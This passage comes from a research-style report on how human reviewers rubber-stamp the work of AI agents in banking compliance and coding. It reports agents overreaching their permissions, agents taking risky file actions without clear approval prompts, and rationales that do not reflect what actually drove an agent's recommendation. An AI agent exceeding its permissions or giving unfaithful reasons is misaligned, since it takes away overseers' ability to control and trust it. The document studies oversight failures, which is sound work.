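Effort alone, however, can explain why a useless explanation makes no difference, but not why explanations made people follow wrong answers more often. The beer and book reviews used the same kind of highlights, which must have taken similar effort to read, yet they had opposite effects on how often people followed wrong recommendations. The document-matching highlights both saved effort and gave people better information, so it's unclear which of these helped.

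An explanation can also change how likely the reviewer thinks an error is, which would account for much of this. The earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile can include both effects. If a check costs $6, the error rate is 2%, and the check has an 80% chance of exposing an error, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error would do more than $375 of harm. The table varies the cost of the check and the error rate.

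| Explanation | Cost of check | Error rate she believes | Check if harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | 2% | $375 |
| Link to the right record | $2 | 2% | $125 |
| Persuasive rationale | $6 | 0.5% | $1,500 |
| Both | $2 | 0.5% | $500 |

The figures in this table are invented, and they extend the effort-based account in a way that still needs testing. With both a link and a persuasive rationale, the reviewer checks fewer cases than with no explanation, even though each check takes a third of the effort. An explanation helps if it reduces the effort of checking more than it reduces her estimate of the error rate. In the document-matching experiment, the better highlights probably did more to reduce effort than suspicion, and the reverse was probably true of the arguments for wrong answers to logic questions.

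### Are fluent rationales accurate?

Most of these experiments used factor lists or highlights, while AI agents usually write their reasons in sentences. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) studied how people use such written answers, and found that explanations strongly affected how much people relied on the answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. This fits the view that explanations help when they make checking easier, since a source gives the reader something to check. The researchers presume that junk sources or broken links would not help.

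People also took contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer might be unreliable. This safeguard may weaken as language models improve, because a newer model could still misjudge some customers but explain its decisions without contradicting itself. A bank could cause the same problem by having a second model polish the agent's drafts before review.

People can also mistake easy reading for understanding. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research on office work in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. A reviewer who reads a smooth two-page account of a customer may similarly overestimate how well she knows the customer.

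The mule-detection system has a safeguard that depends partly on this kind of impression. Experts periodically rate the quality of its narratives in the alert screen, and these ratings are meant to show whether the explanations remain faithful to the model. An expert can judge from the text whether a narrative is clear, but she would have to compare it with the SHAP values behind the score to judge whether it is faithful.

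A rationale can also be accurate about the customer but wrong about why the system reached its answer. Liu and Gao note that a language model's stated reasoning need not reflect what determines the answer. For example, an agent that cites an invoice when recommending that an alert be dismissed might have made the same recommendation without it, because nearly all similar alerts in its examples were dismissed. A reviewer who checks the invoice may confirm that it is genuine but will not learn what produced the recommendation.

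A bank can test for this by removing the invoice from a copy of the case and rerunning the agent. If the agent still recommends dismissal but gives another reason, the invoice was probably not decisive. The test is imperfect because a case can have two sufficient reasons for dismissal. The bank would also need to repeat it several times because an agent's answers can vary between runs. A reviewer cannot run this test from her screen, and the rationale reads the same whether or not the invoice was decisive.

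Liu and Gao's own experiment suggests that reassuring claims may need more checking than alarming ones. They asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

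The experiment tested AI models, so it is only an analogy for human reviewers. But banks have a similar imbalance, because a mistaken escalation gets a further review, while a mistaken dismissal may not.

### A rationale with the decisive fact missing

An invented furniture importer pays $48,000 to a new supplier in Turkey. The bank's software raises an alert because the customer has not paid this company before. The agent writes:

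> The customer has imported furniture for six years and regularly pays overseas suppliers. This payment is close to the customer's average of $45,000. The invoice matches the payment's amount and supplier. The supplier is a registered furniture manufacturer, and a sanctions search found no match. The payment is consistent with the customer's business, so I recommend dismissing the alert.

Every statement in the explanation is true and links to a record. The reviewer opens the company's account history, the invoice, the business register and the sanctions search. The records all match the explanation, and she approves the dismissal.

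The day before the payment, however, three people with no apparent connection to the business paid $47,500 into the importer's account. The importer may be using a genuine-looking invoice to send their money abroad. The rationale describes only where the money went, so it omits the deposits that should have led to an escalation. The records she opened would not necessarily draw her attention to them either.

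Her review took effort, but it was still rubber-stamping, because checking the agent's statements could not have revealed the error. Better links would not have helped either, since they only support claims the agent has made. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could have left out the incoming payments, because the agent may never have looked at them.

A factor list would have had the same weakness if the scoring model considered only the payee and the amount. To find the error, the reviewer needed a question that did not come from the agent's draft, such as "Who provided the money for this payment?" If she had been required to answer it for every overseas transfer, the three deposits would have been hard to miss.

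## What is different about checking an agent's work?

A reviewer checking an AI agent's finished case file starts from the records the agent chose to include. The fraud analysts in the last section's experiments, by contrast, had the order data as well as the model's score, so they could form their own view and compare it with the score. An agent also takes many steps to produce a case file, and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong without making any of them look odd.

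An agent's summary reads the same whether or not the agent left something out, as with the furniture importer's alert. The agent could write "No adverse news found" after twelve searches covering every spelling of the owner's name, or after one search with the name misspelled. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often understood their agents mainly through what they could see the agents doing, which doesn't reliably show what an agent left out.

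### A file about the wrong company

In a hypothetical case, a four-month-old company called Calder Trading Ltd applies for a business account and gives its company registration number on the application form. An older, unrelated business in another town is called Calder Trading Company Ltd. The agent searches the company register by name and picks the older business.

| Step | What the agent reports | What the applicant's own records would show |
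|---|---|---|
| Register entry | Founded in 2011, in good standing | Founded four months ago |
| Owners | Two sisters with half each | An offshore company that belongs to one man |
| Sanctions and news searches | Nothing on either sister | Reports of a fraud investigation into the man |
| Accounts | Fourteen years of steady sales | No accounts yet |
| Expected payments | In line with past sales | No past sales to compare |
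| Risk rating | Low | High, so the bank must check further |

One wrong choice has produced six wrong entries. Each is true of a real company and links to a real record, so a reviewer who opens every link will find that each entry matches its record. The file also looks safer than a correct one would have. The only sign of the mistake is that the application form and the register extract show different numbers. Comparing them takes about 20 seconds, but nothing in the file prompts the reviewer to do it.

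The clean searches also look like independent pieces of evidence. Suppose 1 in 100 such applicants is a front for crime, and each of three searches has a 50% chance of exposing a front. If all three cover the right company and find nothing, the risk falls to about 1 in 800. The results look the same to the reviewer if the searches cover the wrong company, but the bank has then learned nothing about the applicant, so the risk is still 1 in 100.

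Long chains of steps make errors more common and harder to see. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of its files will contain at least one error. Many of these errors will be harmless, such as an outdated phone number, but a wrong match in the first step affects everything that depends on it.

A bank could instead ask staff to approve each action as the agent takes it. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an agent might ask on Monday to update a supplier's account number and on Thursday to pay that supplier's invoice. Both requests look routine, but if a fraudster sent the new account number, approving both sends him the money.

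### What does full verification cost?

If a customer check takes 60 minutes by hand, reading the agent's version might take five. Opening every link to confirm the agent's statements might take another 15, but a reviewer who did this would still approve the Calder file. To find out what the agent missed, she would have to search the register, trace the owners and run the searches herself. That would take the full 60 minutes again, or 65 with the reading.

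A bank that wants to save at least half of the hour each file takes can spend an average of 30 minutes per file on checking. If its staff read every file for five minutes, they can repeat the full work on about 42% of files. Vendors promise much larger savings. Amalgamated Bank expects a cut of more than 90%, which would leave less than three minutes of a 30-minute alert review.

In three minutes, a reviewer can judge whether a file is plausible, meaning that it has all the usual parts, its figures agree with one another and its conclusion is familiar. The Calder file passes all three checks. Plausibility is a weaker test of an agent's work than of a hurried colleague's, because a colleague who skipped the research would probably leave gaps or write something vague, while a language model can write a fluent rationale from the wrong records.

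Checking less can also suit the employee when it doesn't suit the bank. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) expresses this as a gap between two thresholds. Let *U* be the bank's expected net gain if an employee leaves a task to the AI, and *c* the effort she saves. The bank wants her to delegate when *U* is at least zero, but she gains from delegating whenever *U* is at least −*c*. She therefore over-delegates when

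−*c* ≤ *U* < 0

If leaving the ownership check to the agent costs the bank $4 per file in expected errors and saves the employee effort she values at $6, she will leave it to the agent. She can do this even when she judges the agent's reliability accurately, so training her to trust it less would not help.

Workers in other fields also report that checking AI output is a burden and that they are tempted to skip it. Glean, a vendor of workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. According to the newsletter Confluence (2026), these workers spent 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools context, comparing and verifying outputs, and fixing mistakes. Among those who used AI, 69% admitted passing on work they could not stand behind, ranging from work they couldn't have explained to output they believed was wrong. These figures are self-reported and cover AI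 tools in general, but they suggest that many people who skip a check know they are skipping it.

Supervising several agents at once adds to the burden. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that organisations need to work out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate.

### How often do people stop an agent's mistakes?

Some of the most direct figures come from programming, where agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

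A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the software vendor Hyrax, citing Anthropic's results. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier by default, so an independent test would be valuable.

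People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In the group that relied on ordinary human approval, 34 people each saw seven requests in which an agent overreached. They approved 96 of the 238 requests (40%) and stopped the other 60%. This rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the tasks and dangers differed. These participants may have done better because they had no long run of harmless requests to get used to.

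Another group in the experiment wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do. In the first 94 usable responses, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group with ordinary approval (95% interval 10 to 40). Banks make a similar choice when they set rules for which alerts an agent may close, though they presumably write those rules more carefully than participants in an online task.

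People can also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval did not make clear what would happen. One agent asked to run a file called "setup.py", which looks routine but lets any code in that file run. The reports cover only cases where somebody had a problem, so they don't show how often automatic approval does harm.

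Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes. It infers that programmers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Programmers may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to errors, such as wanting a different design. Plans also arrive before the agent has done the work, when changing course takes little effort. A bank's case file is as long as a plan, but it arrives as often as a routine request and comes after the work is finished.

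### Does calling the agent an employee change the review?

Some banks, such as BNY, call their agents digital employees. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether such a label affects how carefully managers check the agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, 17% of them in financial services. In this group, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

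About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed results from the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The HR managers reviewed job descriptions and the finance managers reviewed budgets. Managers in the same field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly drafted them: an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex.

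The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of errors a manager catches, with precision, the share of her flags that are real errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager who catches four of ten errors and wrongly flags two correct items has a recall of 40%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.5. F1 scores are available for the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents.

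The researchers also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents again. Nearly everyone said yes when nothing was at stake. The researchers then added stakes, so that a manager who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Finally, managers divided responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system.

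| Measure | All managers, AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | Managers with agents on charts, AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7 points |
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for further review, with stakes | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
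| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across all managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It is unlikely to have reduced the share of errors caught by more than about four percentage points on average. The human label made no difference to errors caught either.

The effects appeared among managers whose organisations already listed agents on charts. With the AI-employee label, their F1 score was 16% lower than with the tool label, and they made 44% more requests for further review. They caught about 30% of the planted errors instead of 37%, a difference of less than one error in ten. Even with the tool label, managers who knew they were reviewing drafts missed most of the errors. They had about four minutes per document, close to the 4.2 minutes per clearance in the earlier bank-queue example.

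These figures come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a version published in July, which also reports the 16% drop among managers with agents on organization charts and little change for most others.

### How press accounts lost the null result

Several accounts present the subgroup result as if it applied to everyone. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), published by BCG, the consultancy where most of the researchers work, says that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. The 18% may refer to errors caught, which fell by about 19% in the subgroup according to the March figures. The article mentions neither the subgroup nor the lack of an average effect. The researchers' own summary (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues) also leaves out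 the null result.

O'Donnell (2026) applies both the 18% and the 44% figures to participants in general in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*. Rogelberg (2026) likewise reports in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that people who reviewed the AI employee's work found fewer errors. Krass more accurately explains in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the differences were generally insignificant and that the large effect was in one subgroup.

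The subgroup result is plausible but needs replication. If 23% of the 713 managers had agents on their charts, each labelled group included only about 55 of them. The difference in the label's effect between managers with and without agents on their charts has a p-value of about 0.03 for the F1 score, 0.004 for requests for further review, and between 0.06 and 0.08 for the shift in responsibility. A p-value of 0.03 is weak support when researchers examine several outcomes and could have divided the managers in several ways.

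This evidence would be stronger if the researchers had committed to the comparison beforehand. They registered the study before running it, but the public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention organisation charts, and access to the full analysis plan is restricted. In the draft, they argue that the difference is to be expected because the label should matter more where an AI employee is already a real role. They also tested whether daily AI use, firm size or the technology industry produced the same pattern, and none did. But managers with agents on their organisation charts were less senior on average, and the draft reports no such test for seniority.

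The descriptions differed in more than the label. In the finance version, managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some may have checked ALEX-3's work less because they assumed it had a longer record of good work. That would be ordinary automation complacency, and changing the label would not fix it.

The rise in requests for further review is also less of a failing than Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, suggested when he told Fortune that it amounts to "passing the buck". The reward scheme favoured a request from anyone who had caught fewer than half the errors, and the average in this subgroup was well below half. By the researchers' own measure, the AI-employee label raised the share of these managers' decisions about further review that were correct by about 17 percentage points. They may have recognised that they had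 checked badly, or they may have just asked more often in a situation where asking was usually right.

The experiment gives a bank that lists agents as staff a reason to test its own reviewers, but it is not good evidence that those reviewers would catch more errors if the bank renamed the agents.

### When each reviewer relies on the others

Approval can become a formality when several people share responsibility for a file. With the Calder file, the team that runs the agent might count on the reviewer to spot an unusual case. The reviewer knows the team has tested the agent's company matching and that a quality checker will look at a sample of files. The quality checker sees a signed approval and assumes someone has confirmed the company's identity. Each has a sensible reason to rely on the others, so nobody compares the two company numbers.

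Two reviewers who count on each other can leave a bank worse off than one careful person. Suppose a reviewer who knows she is the last check catches 80% of errors, while two who rely on each other catch 50% each. Together, the two catch 75% if their misses are independent. But they will probably skip the same slow checks, and if they miss exactly the same errors, they catch only 50%. This would fit Skitka's finding that a second person did not reduce errors in a flight simulator.

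An agent with a name and a job title can seem like another person to rely on. Krass reports that one organisation in the Wiles study calls its agent Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. A bank can retrain or discipline a careless employee, but it can't hold an agent to account. Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", a gap between who people feel is responsible for an error and who can answer for it.

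*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) examined lack of accountability in six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. People who were less accountable for monitoring an AI's output were more likely to accept it without checking. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made the effect stronger. Complacency reduced people's willingness to oversee the AI, especially when their work depended heavily on that of others.

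Le and Kunz also found that accountability for results weakened the link between complacency and following wrong output. In the earlier experiment, students also made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy. Some of Le and Kunz's outcomes were tendencies and willingness to check, which may overstate what people do in a busy job.

### Can reviewers keep the skill to check?

An analyst who has prepared customer files by hand has probably confused two companies with similar names at least once, and learned from the mistake to compare their register numbers. If agents prepare every file, she no longer practises this work, and new colleagues may never learn it. Wickens raised a similar concern about people who have to take over after using automation for a long time.

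Even a modest loss of skill could matter when errors are rare. The reviewer in the earlier example caught about 44% of errors when 1% of drafts were wrong. If lack of practice reduced her *d′* from 2 to 1.5, she would catch about 22%.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as reviewers lose skill. If an unpractised reviewer takes twice as long and finds half as many errors, the $375 threshold from the earlier example rises to $1,500. She then has a reason to check fewer files, which gives her even less practice.

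*Delegation and Verification under AI* uses a mathematical model of a rational worker to show that, even without psychological bias, very small differences in people's ability to verify an AI's output can lead to sharply different behaviour. One person checks the output, while another who is almost as able delegates and reduces oversight. This suggests that a small loss of skill could be enough to make a reviewer stop checking, although the model does not include gradual skill loss.

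These calculations show how a decline could happen, but they don't show that it is happening in banks. Reviewers may also gain skills that manual work did not teach them, such as recognising the kinds of company an agent tends to confuse. If agents take over only the routine files, staff may get more practice with difficult ones. But those are usually files that somebody has already marked as difficult, and the Calder file arrives marked low risk.

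A bank may not notice a decline for years, because staff who learned to prepare files before it had agents can answer colleagues' questions and catch some of the errors that newer reviewers miss. As these staff leave, the bank could end up with reviewers who have approved thousands of ownership checks but never done one themselves.

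## What is known about over-trust and missed anomalies inside banks?

Studies inside banks show that AI advice sways staff, and supervisors have found that banks miss suspicious activity on a large scale. But there is little evidence that the first causes the second. The strongest study is a field experiment at a German savings bank, followed by a weaker one at a Georgian bank. The Feedzai experiments tested fraud analysts more directly, but the analysts reviewed orders placed with a retailer. Supervisors' findings cover many more institutions, but they mostly concern how firms set up their systems, not how people review the results. Surveys of bankers are the weakest evidence because they record opinions.

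### Bankers with the final say on loans

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans from a set of 24. The loans were real ones from a lending platform, and the researchers already knew which borrowers had defaulted.

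Each banker saw seven facts about a loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, then rated its risk on a seven-level scale and recommended whether to invest. The banker then saw the AI's risk rating and could change both answers. The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans. On test loans, its predictions of whether the borrower would default were correct 73% of the time. The researchers paid bankers for correct recommendations.

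The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's on about 59% of loans before they saw its rating and about 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (a rough 95% interval runs from 8 points worse to 2 points better).

The agreement rate doesn't show whether the bankers relied on the AI too much, because they could have agreed with it mainly when it was right or mainly when it was wrong. An estimate is possible, though. Suppose the AI was right on 70% of the loans. Let *a* be the share of its right recommendations that the bankers agreed with, and *b* the share of its wrong ones. A banker who disagrees with a wrong yes-or-no recommendation must be right, so

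0.7*a* + 0.3*b* = 0.70 (agreement)

0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*) = 0.67 (accuracy)

This gives an *a* of about 76% and a *b* of 55%. For 200 loans, the four outcomes would be:

| | Banker agrees with the AI | Banker disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (140)** | 107 | 33 |
| **AI wrong (60)** | 33 | 27 |

On these figures, the bankers avoided 27 of the AI's errors and accepted 33, but they also went against it on 33 loans where it was right. They accepted too many wrong answers and too few right ones, and the two problems roughly cancelled out. Some of the wrong answers they accepted were probably mistakes they had already made on their own, so not all of them count as over-reliance. The result also depends on the assumption that the AI was right on 70% of the loans. If it was right on only 60%, *b* would be about 66%.

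The ten loans that customers later saw show the same mixture. The AI's recommendation was right on seven, and the bankers' most common final recommendation was also right on seven. The bankers had corrected one of the AI's three errors but replaced one of its correct answers with a wrong one.

The experiment tested judgement more than vigilance. Each banker reviewed ten loans in about ten minutes, and the AI was wrong often, so the bankers never saw a long run of correct answers that could make them careless. Yang and colleagues also showed them only the AI's risk rating, not its recommendation, to make them think. A bank's agent usually presents a conclusion, which may be harder to resist.

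### Customers trusted advice more when a banker was involved

In the experiment's second stage, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, both before and after receiving advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last group got the same advice as the second, with no mention of AI.

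Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with an AI than when it came from an AI alone. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, decisions matched it 79% of the time when it came from the banker with the AI and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference.

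The banker's involvement therefore made the advice more persuasive but not more accurate. Customers benefited because following the advice raised their payoffs. Yang and colleagues warn that the same persuasiveness could harm customers if the AI were unreliable.

Part of the effect may come from the wording, because customers who were told about a banker also read that the banker's commission gave no reason to mislead them, while those with only the AI did not get this assurance. But in a follow-up online experiment, with 87 participants in the analysis, both groups received identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. After adjustment for other differences, people still followed the advice more when it came from a banker working with an AI. The researchers attribute this mainly to emotional trust.

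If a reviewer approves an agent's loan summary without reading it, the next person may similarly trust it more because a colleague has signed it. The experiment tested customers, so applying its result to colleagues is an inference.

### What a loan officer's overrides can show

Many banks already let loan officers override a credit model, so they have long records of people accepting or rejecting the model's advice. These records are harder to interpret than the German experiment because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

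Suppose a model recommends granting 1,000 loans and officers refuse 50 of them, an override rate of 5%. Of the 950 loans they grant, 38 default, or 4%. If 25 of the 50 refused applicants would have defaulted, the officers were very good at spotting the model's errors. If only two would have, the officers did no better than picking 50 applications at random. The override rate is the same in both cases, and the bank can't tell which is true because it never lent to those 50 people.

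When officers approve loans that the model recommended refusing, the bank sees only part of the result. If the model recommends refusing 200 applicants and officers lend to 20 of them, the bank can see that, say, two of the 20 defaulted. But it can't tell whether the officers chose well, because it doesn't know how many of the other 180 would have defaulted.

Default is also an imperfect sign of a bad approval, because a sound loan can fail when the borrower falls ill and a carelessly approved one can still be repaid. Yang and colleagues avoided missing outcomes by using old loans. A bank could test its officers the same way, although old loans leave out the applicants it turned away.

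### Anti-money laundering staff with a chatbot

*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025) reports a master's thesis experiment with 52 of the roughly 60 anti-money laundering staff at a Georgian bank. They summarised a contract in Slovak, prepared a company profile from a Russian document, searched news coverage for signs of risk and checked the background of someone who wanted to open an account. Each person did two tasks by hand and two with a chatbot that used a large language model. Half the staff used the chatbot for one pair of tasks and half for the other pair.

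| Average per task | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.5 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Corrections needed | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.20 | 4.23 |

Staff using AI were somewhat more accurate and saved about 52% of their time. Amalgamated Bank expects its agent to save 90% or more of the time spent on alert reviews, although the tasks differ.

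The experiment doesn't show whether the analysts trusted the chatbot too much, because Bagashvili scored only the finished work. An analyst who corrected a bad answer could get the same score as one who copied a good answer. The average score could also hide harmful errors, as with Skitka's students, who did better overall with an aid but followed most of its wrong instructions.

One result suggests that checking mattered. When people used AI, those who took longer tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), while the correlation for work done by hand was weak and not significant (0.16). The slower AI users may have been verifying the chatbot's answers, but the pattern could also arise because some tasks took longer than others. An analyst who didn't know Slovak could hardly have checked the summary of the Slovak contract against the original.

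The thesis also describes its design inconsistently. The abstract describes five tasks and separate groups with and without AI, while the methods chapter describes four tasks, with every participant working under both conditions. The statistical tests treat the 104 observations per condition as independent, although they came from 52 people, so the results may be less certain than they look. The time saving is large enough to remain credible despite this problem, but the gain in accuracy might not be.

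### What the European Banking Authority counted

National supervisors in the EU report serious weaknesses in firms' anti-money laundering controls to EuReCA, a database run by the European Banking Authority (EBA). The EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025) draws on this database and on a questionnaire answered by 52 supervisory authorities. It states that more than half of EuReCA submissions suggest that serious compliance failures were at least partly due to improper use of "RegTech", which is technology for regulatory compliance, such as software for checking customers, screening names and monitoring transactions.

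According to the detailed report behind the opinion, in 2023 and 2024 supervisors identified 277 material weaknesses linked to such tools, at more than half of the institutions they had reported on. The EBA's press release, *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025), instead refers to over half of serious compliance failures.

The share of institutions and the share of weaknesses that involve software could be very different. Suppose supervisors report ten institutions with four weaknesses each, and six of the institutions have one weakness that involves software. Software is then involved at 60% of the institutions but in only 15% of the weaknesses. None of the versions gives a rate for all EU institutions, because EuReCA includes only those where a supervisor found something seriously wrong.

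The EBA report calls the problem "the unthinking use of RegTech". The causes that supervisors named mostly arise before any reviewer opens a case, although the phrase sounds like rubber-stamping. Fifty-five percent of the authorities saw a significant or very significant risk in outsourcing these tools, and 46% saw one in automation without adequate safeguards. About a third pointed to tools that firms had not tested properly or could not show to be effective. These percentages measure supervisors' concerns, not how often the tools or the staff made mistakes.

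The finding closest to a reviewer's work comes from a report on a small number of fast-growing financial technology firms and others in the same sector. These firms often had too few staff to handle the alerts their software produced, and in some cases the staff lacked the skill to analyse them. Rushed or untrained staff could easily pass suspicious cases, but the report doesn't include the share they missed.

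The opinion also provides little evidence about AI agents, because its data end in December 2024. That autumn, EU banks were still mostly experimenting with general-purpose AI, and only about 10% were testing it for uses such as anti-money laundering.

### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

The Bank of America case shows in more detail how a bank can miss suspicious activity without any reviewer making a mistake. On October 13, 2026, three US agencies announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the bank. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a lawyers' account of the orders, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, imposed $1.2 billion of that total. The bank admitted to willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act from at least January 2018 to July 2025. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which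 supervises national banks, imposed a $750 million penalty, which FinCEN credited against its own.

The bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, generally scored alerts and grouped them by customer instead of sending each one to investigators. It opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Staff had set this threshold by judgement, and the bank kept it until December 2023. Some high-risk factors added only one point. If each of the garden centre's six deposits had earned three points under such a system, the total would have been 18, and no investigator would have seen them.

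The bank's own tests showed that the threshold was too high. Among groups of alerts that scored just below 20 points, 38% to 45% warranted a suspicious activity report (SAR). The industry estimate cited earlier implies that only 5% to 10% of ordinary alerts are genuine, although that figure is for single alerts, not groups. After the bank lowered the threshold, it reviewed old activity and found nearly 8,900 missed SARs, covering nearly $4 billion.

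Other regulators describe the same fault. The OCC's December 2024 order listed the bank's monitoring models, investigations, staffing and training among its unsafe or unsound practices. It also found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening a case, as quoted in Vixio's *Latest Payments News*. Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, also used Event Processor. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, Merrill and the bank filed numerous SARs after reviewing previously uninvestigated groups of alerts.

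Better reviewers could not have caught these cases, because the cases never reached them. A bank's overall detection rate is the share of suspicious cases that reach a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. If 60% reach a reviewer and she catches 80% of them, the bank catches 48%. Even if she caught every case she saw, the bank would catch only 60%.

### Was this over-reliance on automation?

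Legal 500's article concludes that sophisticated monitoring technology is "no substitute" for proper calibration, testing and a compliance team with the power to act. The bank's failure may look like over-reliance on automation, since it depended on software that missed thousands of suspicious cases.

The facts in the same article suggest cost-cutting more than over-trust. Over-trust means believing that a system works, but this bank's validation reports repeatedly warned that it did not. When the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, it described the aim as "case load reduction" and accepted that some SARs would be lost. In 2023, the head of financial crimes had a manager repeat a test that had produced unwelcome results, and the new version's conclusion was that the system was "working as intended". FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance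 costs.

Over-trust may still have played a part. A manager who saw only the repeated test had a reason to believe the system was sound. But the bank as a whole had evidence that it was not, so training staff to recognize automation bias would not have fixed the main problem.

The findings also differ in whether anyone reviewed the suspicious activity.

| Finding | Did a person review it? | What went wrong |
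|---|---|---|
| Groups of alerts below 20 points | Generally no | The system did not open a case |
| Tens of billions of dollars in money orders and similar deposits by high-risk customers | Mostly no | The system barely monitored them |
| A car-auction customer with more than 100 anti-money laundering cases | Yes | Compliance staff advised closing the accounts, but the bank kept the customer |
| Alerts that the bank was still failing to escalate over a year after the 2024 order | Unclear | Either the software or the staff could have stopped them |

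The car-auction customer is the clearest example of activity that people reviewed and the bank allowed to continue, but it wasn't rubber-stamping, and trust in a computer isn't needed to explain it. Compliance staff had noticed the problem and, in 2022, recommended closing the accounts. The relationship team objected, calling the customer "large and valued", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

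The last row could reflect rubber-stamping, especially since the OCC found that staff lacked expertise and training. To confirm this, someone would need to know which alerts a person opened, what she looked at and why she dismissed them.

Staffing connects the two kinds of miss. When Bank of America lowered its threshold, it projected that it would have twice as many investigations and need about 750 more people. If a bank doubled its investigations this way but hired nobody, each investigator would have half as much time per case. Some of the cases that the software used to hide would then reach reviewers with no time to examine them, and the bank would still miss them.

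A similar failure occurred at a US broker-dealer that FinCEN fined $125 million. According to the law firm Troutman, more than 50,000 foreign-currency transfers worth over $10 billion went unmonitored. Again, the main failing was that the transfers never reached a reviewer.

### What bankers say they fear

In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, 34% of 230 US bank professionals named automation bias as the greatest human risk. The survey shows that many in the industry worry about the problem, but not that it is common or that respondents have seen it cause a loss.

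People's opinions can also be a poor guide to their behaviour, as with Skitka's students. A banker who names automation bias as the greatest risk may still approve drafts too readily, or she may work at a bank where reviewers check carefully because they share her concern.

### Why a rubber-stamped loss might never become public

The most direct evidence for the Deloitte hypothesis would be a documented loss that happened because an employee approved an agent's wrong output without checking it. The Bank of America case does not provide this, and neither do the Citigroup cases, because nobody there was approving an AI agent's draft. But even if there were no public cases, that would be weak evidence that such losses don't happen.

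A bank may never discover the anomalies its reviewers miss. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a money-laundering alert, the money moves on and the bank may lose nothing. A bad loan is easier to notice, but by the time the borrower defaults, the bank may blame the economy or the borrower and never check whether anyone verified the agent's summary.

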